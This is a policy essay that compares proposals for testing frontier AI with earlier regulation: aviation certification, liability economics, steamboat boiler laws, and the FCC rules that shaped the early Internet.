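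Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a testing system like the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's). An aircraft maker must show the FAA that a new design is safe before airlines can fly it, and the agency can ground the planes later, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could likewise block the release of a model that failed its tests, or reverse an earlier release. Khan considers this the sharpest difference between the two companies.

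One weakness of the aviation comparison is that the FAA tests aircraft against standards engineers developed over decades, often after accidents, while several of the tests frontier AI would need do not exist yet. The 737 MAX also shows the risk of relying on a company to check its own work, because the FAA had left much of the certification to Boeing employees. OpenAI's plan carries a similar risk, since CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures.

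A sceptic can explain both proposals by self-interest. In October 2025, Sacks had already accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to the law firm Jones Walker. Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, and established companies can afford tests that a start-up cannot. Khan similarly says that OpenAI's audits could work like a toll on newcomers trying to reach the frontier. The rules could still be good, whatever the motive. But OpenAI's plan would free it from differing state laws and let it release any model, so it gave up little by choosing that precedent. Anthropic, by contrast, was asking for a regulator that could stop its own products.

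### Congress before and after the midterms

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill taken from that draft, followed in July. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). By August, no federal framework had left committee in either chamber, The Center Square reported.

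The pressure rose in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development and the other leading AI companies endorsed the idea. In the House, the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to take decisive action to slow the pace. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, replied that the companies could slow down by themselves and understood the technology better than Congress did. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quotes him as wanting to "handle this new technology like we have others in the past". He evidently meant the technologies that Congress had left alone, rather than drugs, aircraft and nuclear power stations, which are licensed.

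Other Republicans used precedents just as loosely. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said the industry needed "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), though the original was a secret government programme under military command. Trump called the alarm a hoax and said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, a blunt form of the argument that existing law is enough.

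On September 29 he and technology executives signed a joint commitment that makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The same day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards. The bill would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes how Cruz blocked the bill. He thought it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted any federal standard to also address the patchwork of state laws. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, doubted that companies preparing for record stock market listings would put safety ahead of shareholders' profits.

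Views did not divide neatly by party. Hawley, who had asked about the atomic bomb in 2023, now wanted compulsory testing before release. He and Blumenthal had a bill to put a testing programme in the Energy Department, which also maintains the American nuclear arsenal. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, rejected a light touch outright. She wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Londoño, reviewing her framework in October, insisted that federal law override state laws. None of these proposals passed before the elections.

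The Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on January 3, 2027. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. AI then became an issue in the contest for Senate leader. In a letter to the two candidates, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) asked for outside evaluation of models, a special Senate committee on AI, and consideration of a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland answered with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He lost to Schumer, but the new leaders include Schatz and Warner (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*), so two sponsors of the safety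 board bill will help to set the agenda.

That makes compulsory testing more likely to get a vote, but it is still much less certain that it would become law. Hickenlooper expects at most 56 Democratic seats, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Some Republicans would have to agree, and Cruz has demanded the override of state laws in return.

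### Did the comparisons decide anything?

The comparisons do not seem to have driven these decisions, because people seldom changed their minds in response to learning how well a comparison fitted. The White House dropped Hassett's idea without anyone needing to show that AI is unlike a drug. Altman supported nuclear-style inspection in 2023 but opposed approval before release in 2025, although nothing about nuclear technology had changed in between. Trump cancelled the May order over competition with China, fearing that it could be "a blocker", although its testing scheme was voluntary. Sacks, Johnson and Cruz also repeatedly brought up China. That worry explains their resistance to new rules better than the history of the Internet does, and they would have had it without that history. The accounts of May rely heavily on anonymous officials, so private motives remain partly a guess.

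Experience of the Internet's harms probably had more influence than the comparisons did. Blackburn had spent years on children's safety online, and she objected to the moratorium because of what Congress had failed to do there. But the comparisons helped people who had already decided to act choose what to ask for. Thierer's tax precedent suggested a temporary ban on state rules, and the tobacco and oil cases gave California reasons to require disclosure. Anthropic's aviation model implies a regulator with the power to stop a product from being used. Even the drug comparison may have had an effect, since a clause forbidding "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" seems to have been written in response to it.

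Politicians mostly used the comparisons to justify positions they held on other grounds. Hickenlooper's letter suggests they don't need the comparisons to make their case. He asked for some of the strictest measures anyone had proposed to the Senate and cited no earlier technology.

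## When markets correct harm without new rules

Economists have a fairly precise account of how harm can stay manageable without new rules, and it describes many ordinary products well.

Suppose a company sells an electric heater with a faulty switch, which overheats and sets fire to a customer's carpet. The customer notices at once, and a fire investigator traces the damage to the heater. The customer sues, and other buyers hear of the fire and choose a different brand. The company pays compensation, loses sales and redesigns the switch so that it doesn't have to pay again. Its rivals check their own switches to avoid the same trouble. Nobody had to write a rule about heater switches, because the general law on negligence and faulty goods was enough.

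### The six conditions

Any step in that story can fail, so the mechanism depends on six conditions:

1. Those harmed can refuse the product or get compensation. If the fire spreads next door, it hurts a neighbour who never chose the heater. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. Unless the neighbour can claim compensation, the company loses nothing by ignoring her.
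2. People soon see the harm and trace it. Lung cancer appears decades after the first cigarette, and by then a smoker may have used several brands. A company that expects nobody to connect it with an injury has little reason to prevent one.
3. The firm can pay. Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt a company, a still larger one costs it nothing extra.
4. The harm can be undone before it recurs. Nobody can undo a death, so for serious injuries the test is whether the company can find and remove the fault before it hurts many more people. If the first accident is a catastrophe, the lesson comes too late.
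5. Existing law applies. A victim cannot sue if a statute shields the company or if the courts do not recognise the injury.
6. Customers can switch to rivals. A monopolist with a faulty product keeps most of its sales.

Markets can sometimes correct harm even when one of the conditions is missing. Losing customers may push a firm to change even if the courts cannot reach it, and a lawsuit may do the same to a monopolist whose customers have no alternative. Both depend on somebody noticing the harm. Switching also does little about externalities, because buyers have no selfish reason to abandon a product that hurts only other people.

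### Bargains and lawsuits

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase showed that even an externality doesn't always require regulation. One of his cases was an English confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the noise costs the doctor $300 a month and quieter machines would cost the confectioner $100 a month. If the doctor has a legal right to quiet, the confectioner will switch to the quieter machines. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the doctor can offer him $200 a month to switch, which leaves both better off. The noise stops in either case, and the legal right affects only who pays.

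Bargaining can correct harm without new rules when both sides know their rights and can negotiate cheaply. Coase himself thought bargaining was usually costly. A factory cannot negotiate with every household affected by its smoke, and a driver cannot negotiate in advance with every pedestrian he might hit.

Courts can correct some harms when people cannot bargain. A firm that expects to pay for every injury it causes will take any precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents. According to Schwartzstein and Shleifer, the standard view in law and economics is therefore that a well-meaning government would seldom need to regulate if the courts enforced contracts and handled injury claims. They disagree, because fear of lawsuits can deter firms from innovations that would benefit everyone. They think a safety standard can help if firms that comply with it face lower damages or none.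 On this view, a rule set in advance may sometimes encourage innovation.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1983) named four factors that determine whether lawsuits work better than advance rules. Lawsuits do worse when firms cannot pay for the harm they cause, when firms are likely to escape being sued, and when firms know less about the risk than a regulator does. The fourth factor is administrative cost, in which Shavell includes lawyers' fees and the litigants' time as well as the expense of running the courts. It usually favours lawsuits, because they cost money only after somebody has been hurt, whereas inspectors have to visit safe firms too.

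### How much care a firm will take

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the problem into a formula. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L the size of the loss. More care makes an accident less likely. Society as a whole does best when the firm chooses the x that minimises

x + p(x)L

which is the cost of care plus the expected loss. The firm, however, looks only at what it expects to pay. If q is the chance that a court holds it liable after an accident, and A is the value of its assets, the firm minimises

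x + q · p(x) · min(L, A)

where min(L, A) means whichever of the two is smaller. The two formulas match when q is 1 and the firm's assets cover the loss. Otherwise the firm takes too little care.

Two invented examples show how much this can matter. In both, a court is certain to hold the firm liable, so q is 1.

A shop can spend $5 on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10,000 loss from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, which lowers the expected loss from $100 to $10. If the shop is liable for the loss, it has reason to take the precaution, because it can afford to pay the $10,000 and spending $5 saves it $90 on average. It would take the precaution even if victims rarely sued, as long as courts held it liable for more than one accident in 18.

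A firm with assets of $100 billion can spend $200 million to cut the chance of a $1 trillion harm from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent. This would reduce society's expected loss from $1 billion to $100 million, a gain of $900 million. But the firm can lose no more than $100 billion, so its own expected loss would fall only from $100 million to $10 million. The firm declines because it would spend $200 million to save only $90 million.

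The second firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for the full harm it might cause, so liability only partly deters it. Even a rich firm can be judgment-proof if the potential harm is large enough relative to its assets. Fear of losing customers does not solve the problem, because a firm cannot lose more than it is worth. However, the firm would take this precaution if it had assets above about $222 billion, well short of a trillion, because the precaution costs little compared with the harm it prevents.

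*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) finds that the legal rule also makes some difference. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Because a careful firm avoids liability under negligence, it has a stronger reason to take care. In the example, a firm would need about $200 billion in assets, instead of $222 billion, to have reason to take the $200 million precaution, provided that courts treated the precaution as part of reasonable care. Neither rule would lead a firm with $100 billion to take it.

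Judgment-proof firms also take on too many dangerous projects. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant simply because most of the possible loss would fall on others.

Liability insurance could help, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. Someone with $30,000 in assets who insures against a $100,000 claim spends 70% of the premium covering losses he would never have had to pay. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. According to Shavell, this improves safety if the insurer can check how careful the customer is and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, compulsory insurance may reduce safety, because the customer no longer risks even his own assets.

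Regulators have a different weakness. They know less about each firm's circumstances than the firm does, so in Shavell's model they can set only one standard, suited to the average firm. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Lawsuits avoid this because each firm acts on what it knows about itself.

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that combining liability with regulation is generally best when the threat of a lawsuit is weaker than it should be but still has some force. The government can then set a lower safety standard than it would under regulation alone, because fear of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires. If the threat is very weak, the government has to rely on the standard alone. In the model, no standard is needed if firms can pay in full and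 victims always sue, so the case for relying on existing law is strongest under those conditions.

### Steamboats before regulation

Steamboats are a historical test case. In the early nineteenth century, they carried passengers along the Mississippi and its tributaries with no federal safety rules, and their high-pressure boilers sometimes exploded. An explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, and another on the *Moselle* near Cincinnati killed 151 in April 1838.

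Several of the six conditions were only weakly met. Everyone could see a boiler explosion, but even scientists disagreed about its cause, and many people blamed careless engineers. Most explosions happened at or near docks, partly because the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat stopped. The fire kept burning, so the water level fell and the exposed metal grew hot and weak. Boatmen knew that low water was dangerous, but they didn't know why.

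Lawsuits were not much help either. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that few victims sued, partly because steamboat owners were typically too poor to pay. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) says that some state laws may not have let a dead passenger's family sue. Passengers could choose another boat but could hardly judge the state of its boilers.

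Travel nevertheless became safer. Langlois and colleagues estimated how many miles passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers each year, which earlier historians lacked the data to do. Based on their estimates, explosions per person-mile in 1848–52 averaged less than a fifth of the rate in 1825–29. Deaths per person-mile fell by only a little more than half, because the later explosions, on larger and more crowded boats, killed more people on average.

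Mechanics and boatbuilders made most of the improvements in small steps. They replaced cast iron with wrought iron at the ends of boilers, fitted glass gauges that showed the water level, and adopted a separate pump that kept working while the boat was docked. Supporters of light regulation expect this sort of learning, and it happened even though victims rarely won damages. Owners also had their own reason to prevent explosions, which could destroy their boats.

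But the government helped even before it regulated. After the *Helen McGregor* disaster, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate, in what historians consider the first federal research grant. Its team spent years on experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Few boatmen saw the results at first, because the institute published them only in its journal and in 500 copies of a report. In 1849 the commissioner of patents included long extracts in his own report, which had a printing of 10,000. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have improved safety more than the regulations did.

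### The laws of 1838 and 1852

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in July 1838. It required inspections but relied mainly on stronger remedies after accidents. An explosion now counted as evidence of negligence in a lawsuit, and a captain, engineer or pilot whose carelessness killed someone could be charged with manslaughter.

These remedies had little effect. A legal presumption of negligence does not help a victim if the defendant has no money. Juries refused to convict crewmen of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness. Mashaw reports that federal prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine, and that six of those convicted had their penalties reduced or cancelled.

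The inspections were no better. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, often without knowing much about the applicants, and the law did not define a sound boiler. Owners paid an inspector $5 for each certificate. Because a boat passed through many districts, its owner could look for the most lenient inspector. Inspectors competed for customers, as firms in a market do, but their customers were the owners rather than the passengers at risk. Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect on explosions or deaths.

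In 1852 Congress tried advance rules with stronger enforcement. Salaried federal inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The law capped working pressure and required two safety valves, one of them in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it. Inspectors licensed engineers and pilots and could revoke their licences. A board of nine supervising inspectors wrote further rules and heard appeals.

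Deaths then fell sharply. A government report counted 1,571 deaths in the five years before the law and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. Mashaw warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which almost certainly exaggerated. Newspaper counts for the late 1850s were nearly twice the inspectors' counts. If the earlier figure was inflated to the same degree, the true fall was about 60 percent instead of 80. Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* included a claim that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the law's first seven months. The claim came from a man who had campaigned for the law, and seven months is a short time for accidents as irregular as these.

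Langlois and colleagues used more than newspapers as sources and allowed for the growth in traffic. Deaths from explosions averaged about 0.10 per million person-miles in the eight years up to 1852 and 0.03 in the next eight. Part of that fall would have happened without the law, so the three economists extended the earlier trend to estimate what the explosion rate would have been. The actual rate was less than a quarter of their estimate in 1853 but nearly 60 percent of it by 1860, because the projected rate kept falling while the actual rate levelled off. Such projections are uncertain, and something else may have changed in the same years. But when the economists tested other dates for the break in the trend, 1852 fitted best.

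So the stronger law probably saved many lives by speeding up an improvement that was already under way. Both sides of the AI debate can use this history. Langlois and colleagues note that the risk of dying in a boiler explosion was roughly comparable to the risk of car travel during much of the twentieth century, which hardly suggests an industry out of control. But by 1852 fatal accidents had gone on for decades, and the remedies that advocates of light regulation prefer had contributed little. The country could tolerate learning slowly because each explosion destroyed one boat.

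### Inspection by insurers

The commissioner of patents, Edmund Burke, did not want more complex federal regulation. He proposed stronger liability, including making a steamboat company's shareholders pay if the company could not, and he expected insurers to demand safer boats. An insurer that has to pay for explosions has good reason to inspect boilers, and it is able to do so. But according to a historian whom Mashaw cites, American underwriters had stopped covering boiler explosions by 1842. After the 1852 law, the supervising inspectors reported that insurers were much more willing to cover boats that had passed federal inspection. The rules seem to have helped the insurance market rather than replaced it. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers cannot price AI's risks until the law is clear about who is liable.

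Britain relied on private inspection for much longer, at least for factory boilers. Bartrip describes in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* how the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association of boiler users in Manchester in 1855. Members paid £2 to join and thirty shillings a year for each boiler. The association's inspectors visited regularly and gave advice, which members could ignore. Fairbairn wanted to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

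Only a fraction of Manchester's boiler users joined the association. Some stayed away because it paid nothing if a boiler it had inspected blew up. Its committee opposed insurance because it thought this would make owners careless. Rival companies, the first founded in 1859, sold insurance and inspection together and took so much business that the association had to offer a similar guarantee in 1864. Competition had improved the service, but many owners bought a token policy of perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection, and with so little at stake the insurer sometimes did not inspect.

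Recorded deaths from boiler explosions in Britain rose from 209 in the 1840s to 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better records and the spread of steam engines explain part of the increase, though Bartrip finds that deaths grew faster than the total power of the engines. A voluntary inspection scheme could therefore exist for 15 years without reaching many of the boilers that exploded, though the figures are not evidence that inspection failed where owners used it.

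British law also gave owners little reason to join. An injured worker could not win damages from his employer if a fellow worker's negligence had caused the accident. When somebody died, a coroner's jury with no engineering knowledge investigated and almost always found the death accidental. Fairbairn complained that owners often took this verdict as "a licence for a repetition of neglect". Bartrip concludes that the courts' failure to adapt to new technology was a major and neglected reason Victorian governments turned to regulation.

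### Regulators fail too

When a market fails to correct a harm, a regulator will not necessarily do better. The 1838 law contained plain mistakes. Congress told crews to open the safety valves whenever a boat stopped, which in some circumstances may have caused explosions. It also required iron rods or chains in place of the hemp ropes that connected the wheel to the rudder, because rope could burn or break. The iron made boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the requirement in 1843. Expert regulators could still run into problems after 1852. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a dispute over the Evans guard, a safety device the Treasury had introduced on the western rivers.

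Regulators and legislators can also focus on the wrong danger. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that vivid risks get too much attention and others too little. Steamboat owners complained in 1840 that sailing ships killed far more people. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but Langlois and colleagues also think that stagecoaches and ocean-going ships were considerably more dangerous than steamboats, even though a boiler explosion close to home alarmed the public more.

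The other common objection is regulatory capture, the charge that David Sacks made against Anthropic. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that capture is the norm. A rule may be worth millions to each of a few firms and cost each customer a few cents, so the firms lobby and the customers do not notice. Capture does not require bribery, because regulators depend on the industry for expertise, and many have worked in it or hope to.

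In Mark Twain's account, which Mashaw cites, a new pilot on the Mississippi needed the signatures of two licensed pilots, so once every licensed pilot belonged to the same association, it could keep newcomers out. Engineers' societies wanted to run the examinations for engineers' licences, but the supervising inspectors refused. Capture by the pilots probably made them more expensive to hire, but boats still became safer, so a partly captured regulator can be better than none.

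An industry can also capture the politicians who decide whether to regulate. In 1869 three British members of Parliament introduced a bill to require boiler inspection under government rules. A private boiler insurance company sent its board members to London to lobby against it, and the sponsors withdrew the bill without a debate. A parliamentary committee then studied the question and rejected compulsory inspection. Its chairman also sat on the committee of Fairbairn's association. The parliamentary committee gave some reasonable arguments, including the fear that owners would become careless once an inspector had taken responsibility. But the private inspectors had a business to protect, and no trade union official testified for the workers closest to the boilers.

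## The rules the Internet grew up under

The American Internet of the 1990s had no regulator of its own, but most people reached it by telephone, over one of the most heavily regulated networks in the country. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and state regulators controlled what telephone companies charged, whom they had to serve and what customers could plug into the line. They had also spent decades subsidising rural service, so 94 percent of homes had a telephone by 1998. The FCC chose not to extend these rules to the online services that used the lines. Premise 2 of the argument for copying the Internet model is that the United States left the Internet largely to private firms and existing law. This is true of the online services but not of the telephone network they ran on.

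### Public money and the handover of 1995

The Internet began as ARPANET, a research project funded by the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). In 1969 engineers from Bolt, Beranek and Newman installed its first four switching computers, three at universities and one at the Stanford Research Institute, and linked them by telephone lines. The first data to travel between Stanford and Los Angeles crashed the system, according to *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999). ARPANET used packet switching, which cuts a message into small pieces and sends each by whatever route is free, whereas a telephone call holds one path open until the call ends.

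In the 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF) built NSFNET, a backbone that connected the networks of American universities. The NSF later upgraded it from 56,000 bits a second to 45 million (Werbach, 1997, *Digital Tornado*). The NSF reserved the backbone for research and education, so companies that wanted to carry commercial traffic built their own. In 1995 the NSF shut NSFNET down, and private networks such as those of MCI, Sprint and PSINet took over. Unlike telephone companies, the new backbone companies had no legal duty to connect with one another on reasonable terms. They settled by private contract who would carry whose traffic and at what price.

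By then taxpayers had funded the network for more than two decades. The companies that entered the market after 1995 started with working technology, agreed technical standards and millions of existing users, so the policy of the 1990s looks less decisive. Supporters of light regulation can accept this history without contradicting themselves, because public funding is not regulation.

### The right to plug in a modem

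For most of the twentieth century AT&T ran the long-distance network, owned most of the local telephone companies and made the telephones. Its tariff, the list of prices and conditions it filed with the FCC, forbade customers to attach anything the company had not supplied. The ban even covered the Hush-a-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing. The FCC upheld the ban in 1955. In 1956 a federal appeals court took the first step towards an open network by overturning that decision. It reasoned that customers may use their telephones in ways that benefit them and do not harm the public.

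In 1959 Thomas Carter invented the Carterfone, which let people on mobile radios talk to people on ordinary telephones. AT&T warned its customers that they would face penalties for using it, although the tariff allowed AT&T equipment that did the same job. Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the court referred the question to the FCC, which struck down the restriction in 1968. Customers could then attach any maker's equipment that did not harm the network.

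Telephone companies were slow to change their tariffs, so in 1975 the FCC adopted technical standards known as Part 68. A manufacturer that registered its equipment as meeting them could sell it without a telephone company's permission. The most important product to benefit was the modem, which turns a computer's data into sounds that a telephone line can carry. Oxman thinks the Internet probably could not have developed without Part 68. That may be too strong, because people could already use acoustic couplers, which were slow and clumsy cradles that played the sounds into a telephone's handset.

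Part 68 was an advance rule, but it widened the market because the gatekeeper it replaced was a monopoly that sold its own equipment.

### Basic and enhanced services

In 1966, three years before ARPANET carried its first message, the FCC opened an inquiry into companies that sold computer time over telephone lines. Banks and large shops were renting out spare time on their mainframes. Stockbrokers used such services to look up prices, and airlines to take reservations. According to History of Computer Communications, an online history, the FCC official Bernard Strassburg told an audience of computer professionals that October that it was still unresolved who could compete in which business, what the lines would cost, and how to keep information private.

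This was the first of three proceedings that lawyers call the Computer Inquiries. The FCC had to decide whether the data firms should be common carriers like the telephone companies, which had to serve everyone on non-discriminatory terms. In 1971 it decided against this, because many firms already sold data processing and others could freely enter the market.

The FCC also had to decide what to do about telephone companies that wanted to sell their own data services. Data firms needed telephone lines to operate, so a telephone company could give a rival slow or expensive lines. It could also use the income from its captive telephone customers to undercut the rival's prices. The FCC therefore made carriers run any data business through a separate company and treat competitors exactly as they treated that company.

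The line between communication and data processing was hard to draw. At first the FCC counted the switching of messages between computers as communication. A source quoted in History of Computer Communications said that under those rules ARPA's network would have had to operate as a common carrier if anyone had sold it to the public.

In 1980 the FCC adopted a more durable distinction. A basic service moves the customer's information without changing it. An enhanced service uses a computer to change the information, add to it, or let the customer interact with stored information. When somebody collects voicemail, the telephone call is a basic service and the voicemail system is an enhanced one. Oxman compares the telephone line to an oil pipeline and an Internet provider to a refinery partway along it. The FCC regulated telephone lines but not Internet providers. In 1996 Congress kept the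 division but renamed the categories "telecommunications services" and "information services".

The third inquiry, in 1986, allowed telephone companies to run data services in-house if they accepted other safeguards. The FCC lawyer Robert Cannon described the rules as they stood in *Where Internet Service Providers and Telephone Companies Compete* (2001). A carrier had to sell its rivals the same lines on the same terms that its own data business received, warn them of network changes that would affect them, and submit to independent audits of its accounts. It could not use its records to identify households that had bought a fast data line and then try to sell them its own Internet access. An Internet provider that suspected a violation could sue for damages or ask the FCC to investigate, and the FCC could impose substantial fines.

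Providers needed this protection because they were both customers and competitors of the telephone companies. But the protection was never fully settled. A federal appeals court threw out some of the 1986 rules, and the FCC kept parts of the system in place for years under an interim order.

### The exemption from per-minute charges

Long-distance calls used to subsidise local ones. The FCC's *Trends in Telephone Service* (1996) explains that by the early 1980s two-thirds of the price of a long-distance call went to local telephone companies, which reduced the pressure to raise monthly bills. AT&T could arrange this internally because it owned most of the local and long-distance companies. New competitors such as MCI did not want to share their income with AT&T's subsidiaries. In 1984, the year of AT&T's breakup, the FCC introduced access charges, which long-distance companies paid to local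 ones for every minute of a call.

Data services also used local lines to send information between states, so the same reasoning seemed to apply to them. The FCC exempted them in 1983, fearing that a sudden rise in costs would hurt them badly. It treated an enhanced service provider as an ordinary business customer, who paid a fixed monthly price for a line and nothing for incoming calls. The FCC regarded the exemption as temporary, and in 1987 it proposed ending it. Critics called the proposal a "modem tax", and the FCC withdrew it after intense opposition.

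Local telephone companies thought the exemption was a subsidy, and some supporters of free markets agreed. Thierer himself published an article entitled "End Free Ride on the Internet" in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 1997. *Cyberjam*, a 1998 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, argued that the exemption caused congestion on the telephone network. Werbach explains that engineers had designed local exchanges for calls of three to five minutes, with one path through the exchange for every four to eight customers. Somebody who stayed online all evening occupied a path that several neighbours might need.

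Internet companies responded with a study they had commissioned, which found that congestion was local and easy to fix. It also found that telephone companies had earned about $1.4 billion in 1995 from extra lines that households ordered to go online, far more than the necessary upgrades would cost. An industry group that monitored the network had recorded no major failures due to Internet use. The exemption stayed, but it is an awkward example of light regulation, since it gave one group of businesses better terms than another for similar use of the same wires.

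### A dial-up provider in 1995

An invented example shows how much these rules were worth. Suppose that in 1995 a small Internet provider has 100 telephone lines for its 1,000 customers to call, and each customer spends 20 hours a month online. It charges $20 a month for unlimited use. Oxman found hundreds of providers charging slightly less than that in 1999. In 1995 many providers still charged by the hour beyond a certain limit, and unlimited plans became common after AT&T offered one for $19.95 in early 1996.

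Each customer pays about $20 a month for a home telephone line and $20 for the Internet. The provider takes in $20,000 a month. The FCC's *Rates and Price Indices* gives $41.80 as the 1995 average monthly charge for a business with a single line. At that rate, the provider pays about $4,200 a month for its lines. The rest of its income has to cover modems, staff and its own connection to the backbone.

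Without the exemption, the provider would also have paid access charges. From July 1995 the average was 6.16 cents for each minute of a long-distance conversation, which paid for the local networks at both ends. A call to a nearby Internet provider uses only one local network, so the better estimate is the charge for the end where a call begins. By the FCC's formula, in cents per minute, this was

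1.07 × (0.74 + 1.96) + 0.21 ≈ 3.1

where 0.74 helped to pay for the customer's line, 1.96 paid for switching and transmission that varied with use, 0.21 covered equipment with a fixed monthly price, and the factor of 1.07 allowed for the time it takes to dial and connect.

Each customer's 1,200 minutes would then have cost the provider about $37, or about $37,000 for all 1,000 customers, nearly twice its income. A $20 subscription would have covered less than 11 hours online. The provider would have had to raise its price to about $57 or charge by the minute, and either would have made people spend less time online.

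Without Carterfone and Part 68, the telephone company could have barred the customer from using any modem but its own. It could have done the same to the provider, which needed 100 modems.

Without the Computer Inquiries, the telephone company could have refused the provider's order for 100 lines, delayed it for months, or charged the provider more than it charged its own Internet business. Most areas had only one local telephone company, so the provider could seldom have gone elsewhere. The FCC might also have classed the provider as a common carrier, which would have required a firm with 1,000 customers to file its prices with the government and defend them.

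The calculation probably overstates what the exemption was worth. Werbach argues that access charges were far above the real cost of carrying a call, so a fair charge for data calls would have been lower. Unlimited use also depended on the flat monthly price American households paid for local calls, which state regulators oversaw. British households paid by the minute for local calls, including calls to an Internet provider. Oxman thinks that this and the high price of business lines held back Internet use in Britain and similar European countries. American providers earned more than $15 billion in 1998, compared with $4 billion for providers in all of Europe. The gap is large, but Europe differed in many other ways, including how many homes had a computer, so it doesn't show how much of the American lead came from the exemption.

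### The hands-off laws of 1996 to 1998

The FCC had left data services alone mostly through technical decisions that few people outside the industry followed. Between 1996 and 1998, Congress and the Clinton administration made this hands-off approach a general policy.

The first of these rules was Section 230, part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which also opened local telephone service to competition. In 1991 a federal court had ruled that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory post because it did not screen what users wrote. In 1995 a New York court ruled that another service, Prodigy, could be liable for one because it did screen posts, as a publisher would. The two rulings gave services a reason not to remove anything. Under Section 230, a service is not treated as the publisher of what its users post, and it is not liable for removing material in good faith.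 Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply. The section also commits the United States to keeping the Internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

The same Act made it a crime to send or display indecent material online where minors could see it. The Supreme Court struck down that part in June 1997, so the remaining law regulated the Internet more lightly than the one Congress had passed.

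A few days later the Clinton White House published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which set out five principles:

1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
3. Where government has to be involved, it should support a predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment.
4. Governments should recognise the unique qualities of the Internet.
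5. Electronic commerce should have a consistent legal framework across borders.

The Framework was partly an attempt to prevent others from imposing their own rules. It said that several countries were already moving towards taxes, licences and price controls for online services. It also warned that rules written for telephones, radio and television might not fit the Internet.

But the Framework left government with a good deal to do, so it doesn't support the view that markets need no help. It listed ensuring competition, preventing fraud, and protecting privacy and intellectual property as legitimate reasons to intervene. It also called for laws that would make electronic contracts and signatures valid. On electronic payments, it considered detailed rules premature and favored watching each experiment. But it added that in the longer term "industry self-regulation alone may not fully address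 all issues", and that government might have to keep payment systems sound and protect consumers.

The Framework also left Congress to decide when an online service should pay for its users' copyright violations, and Congress did so in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of October 1998. A service that hosts users' files does not have to pay damages for an infringing file it did not know about if it removes the file promptly after the copyright owner complains. It must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat offenders. This protection, called a safe harbour, is narrower than Section 230, which protects a service even if it ignores a complaint. Copyright owners, including film studios and record companies, had more political influence than potential victims of defamation, and they kept a remedy against online services that defamation victims lost.

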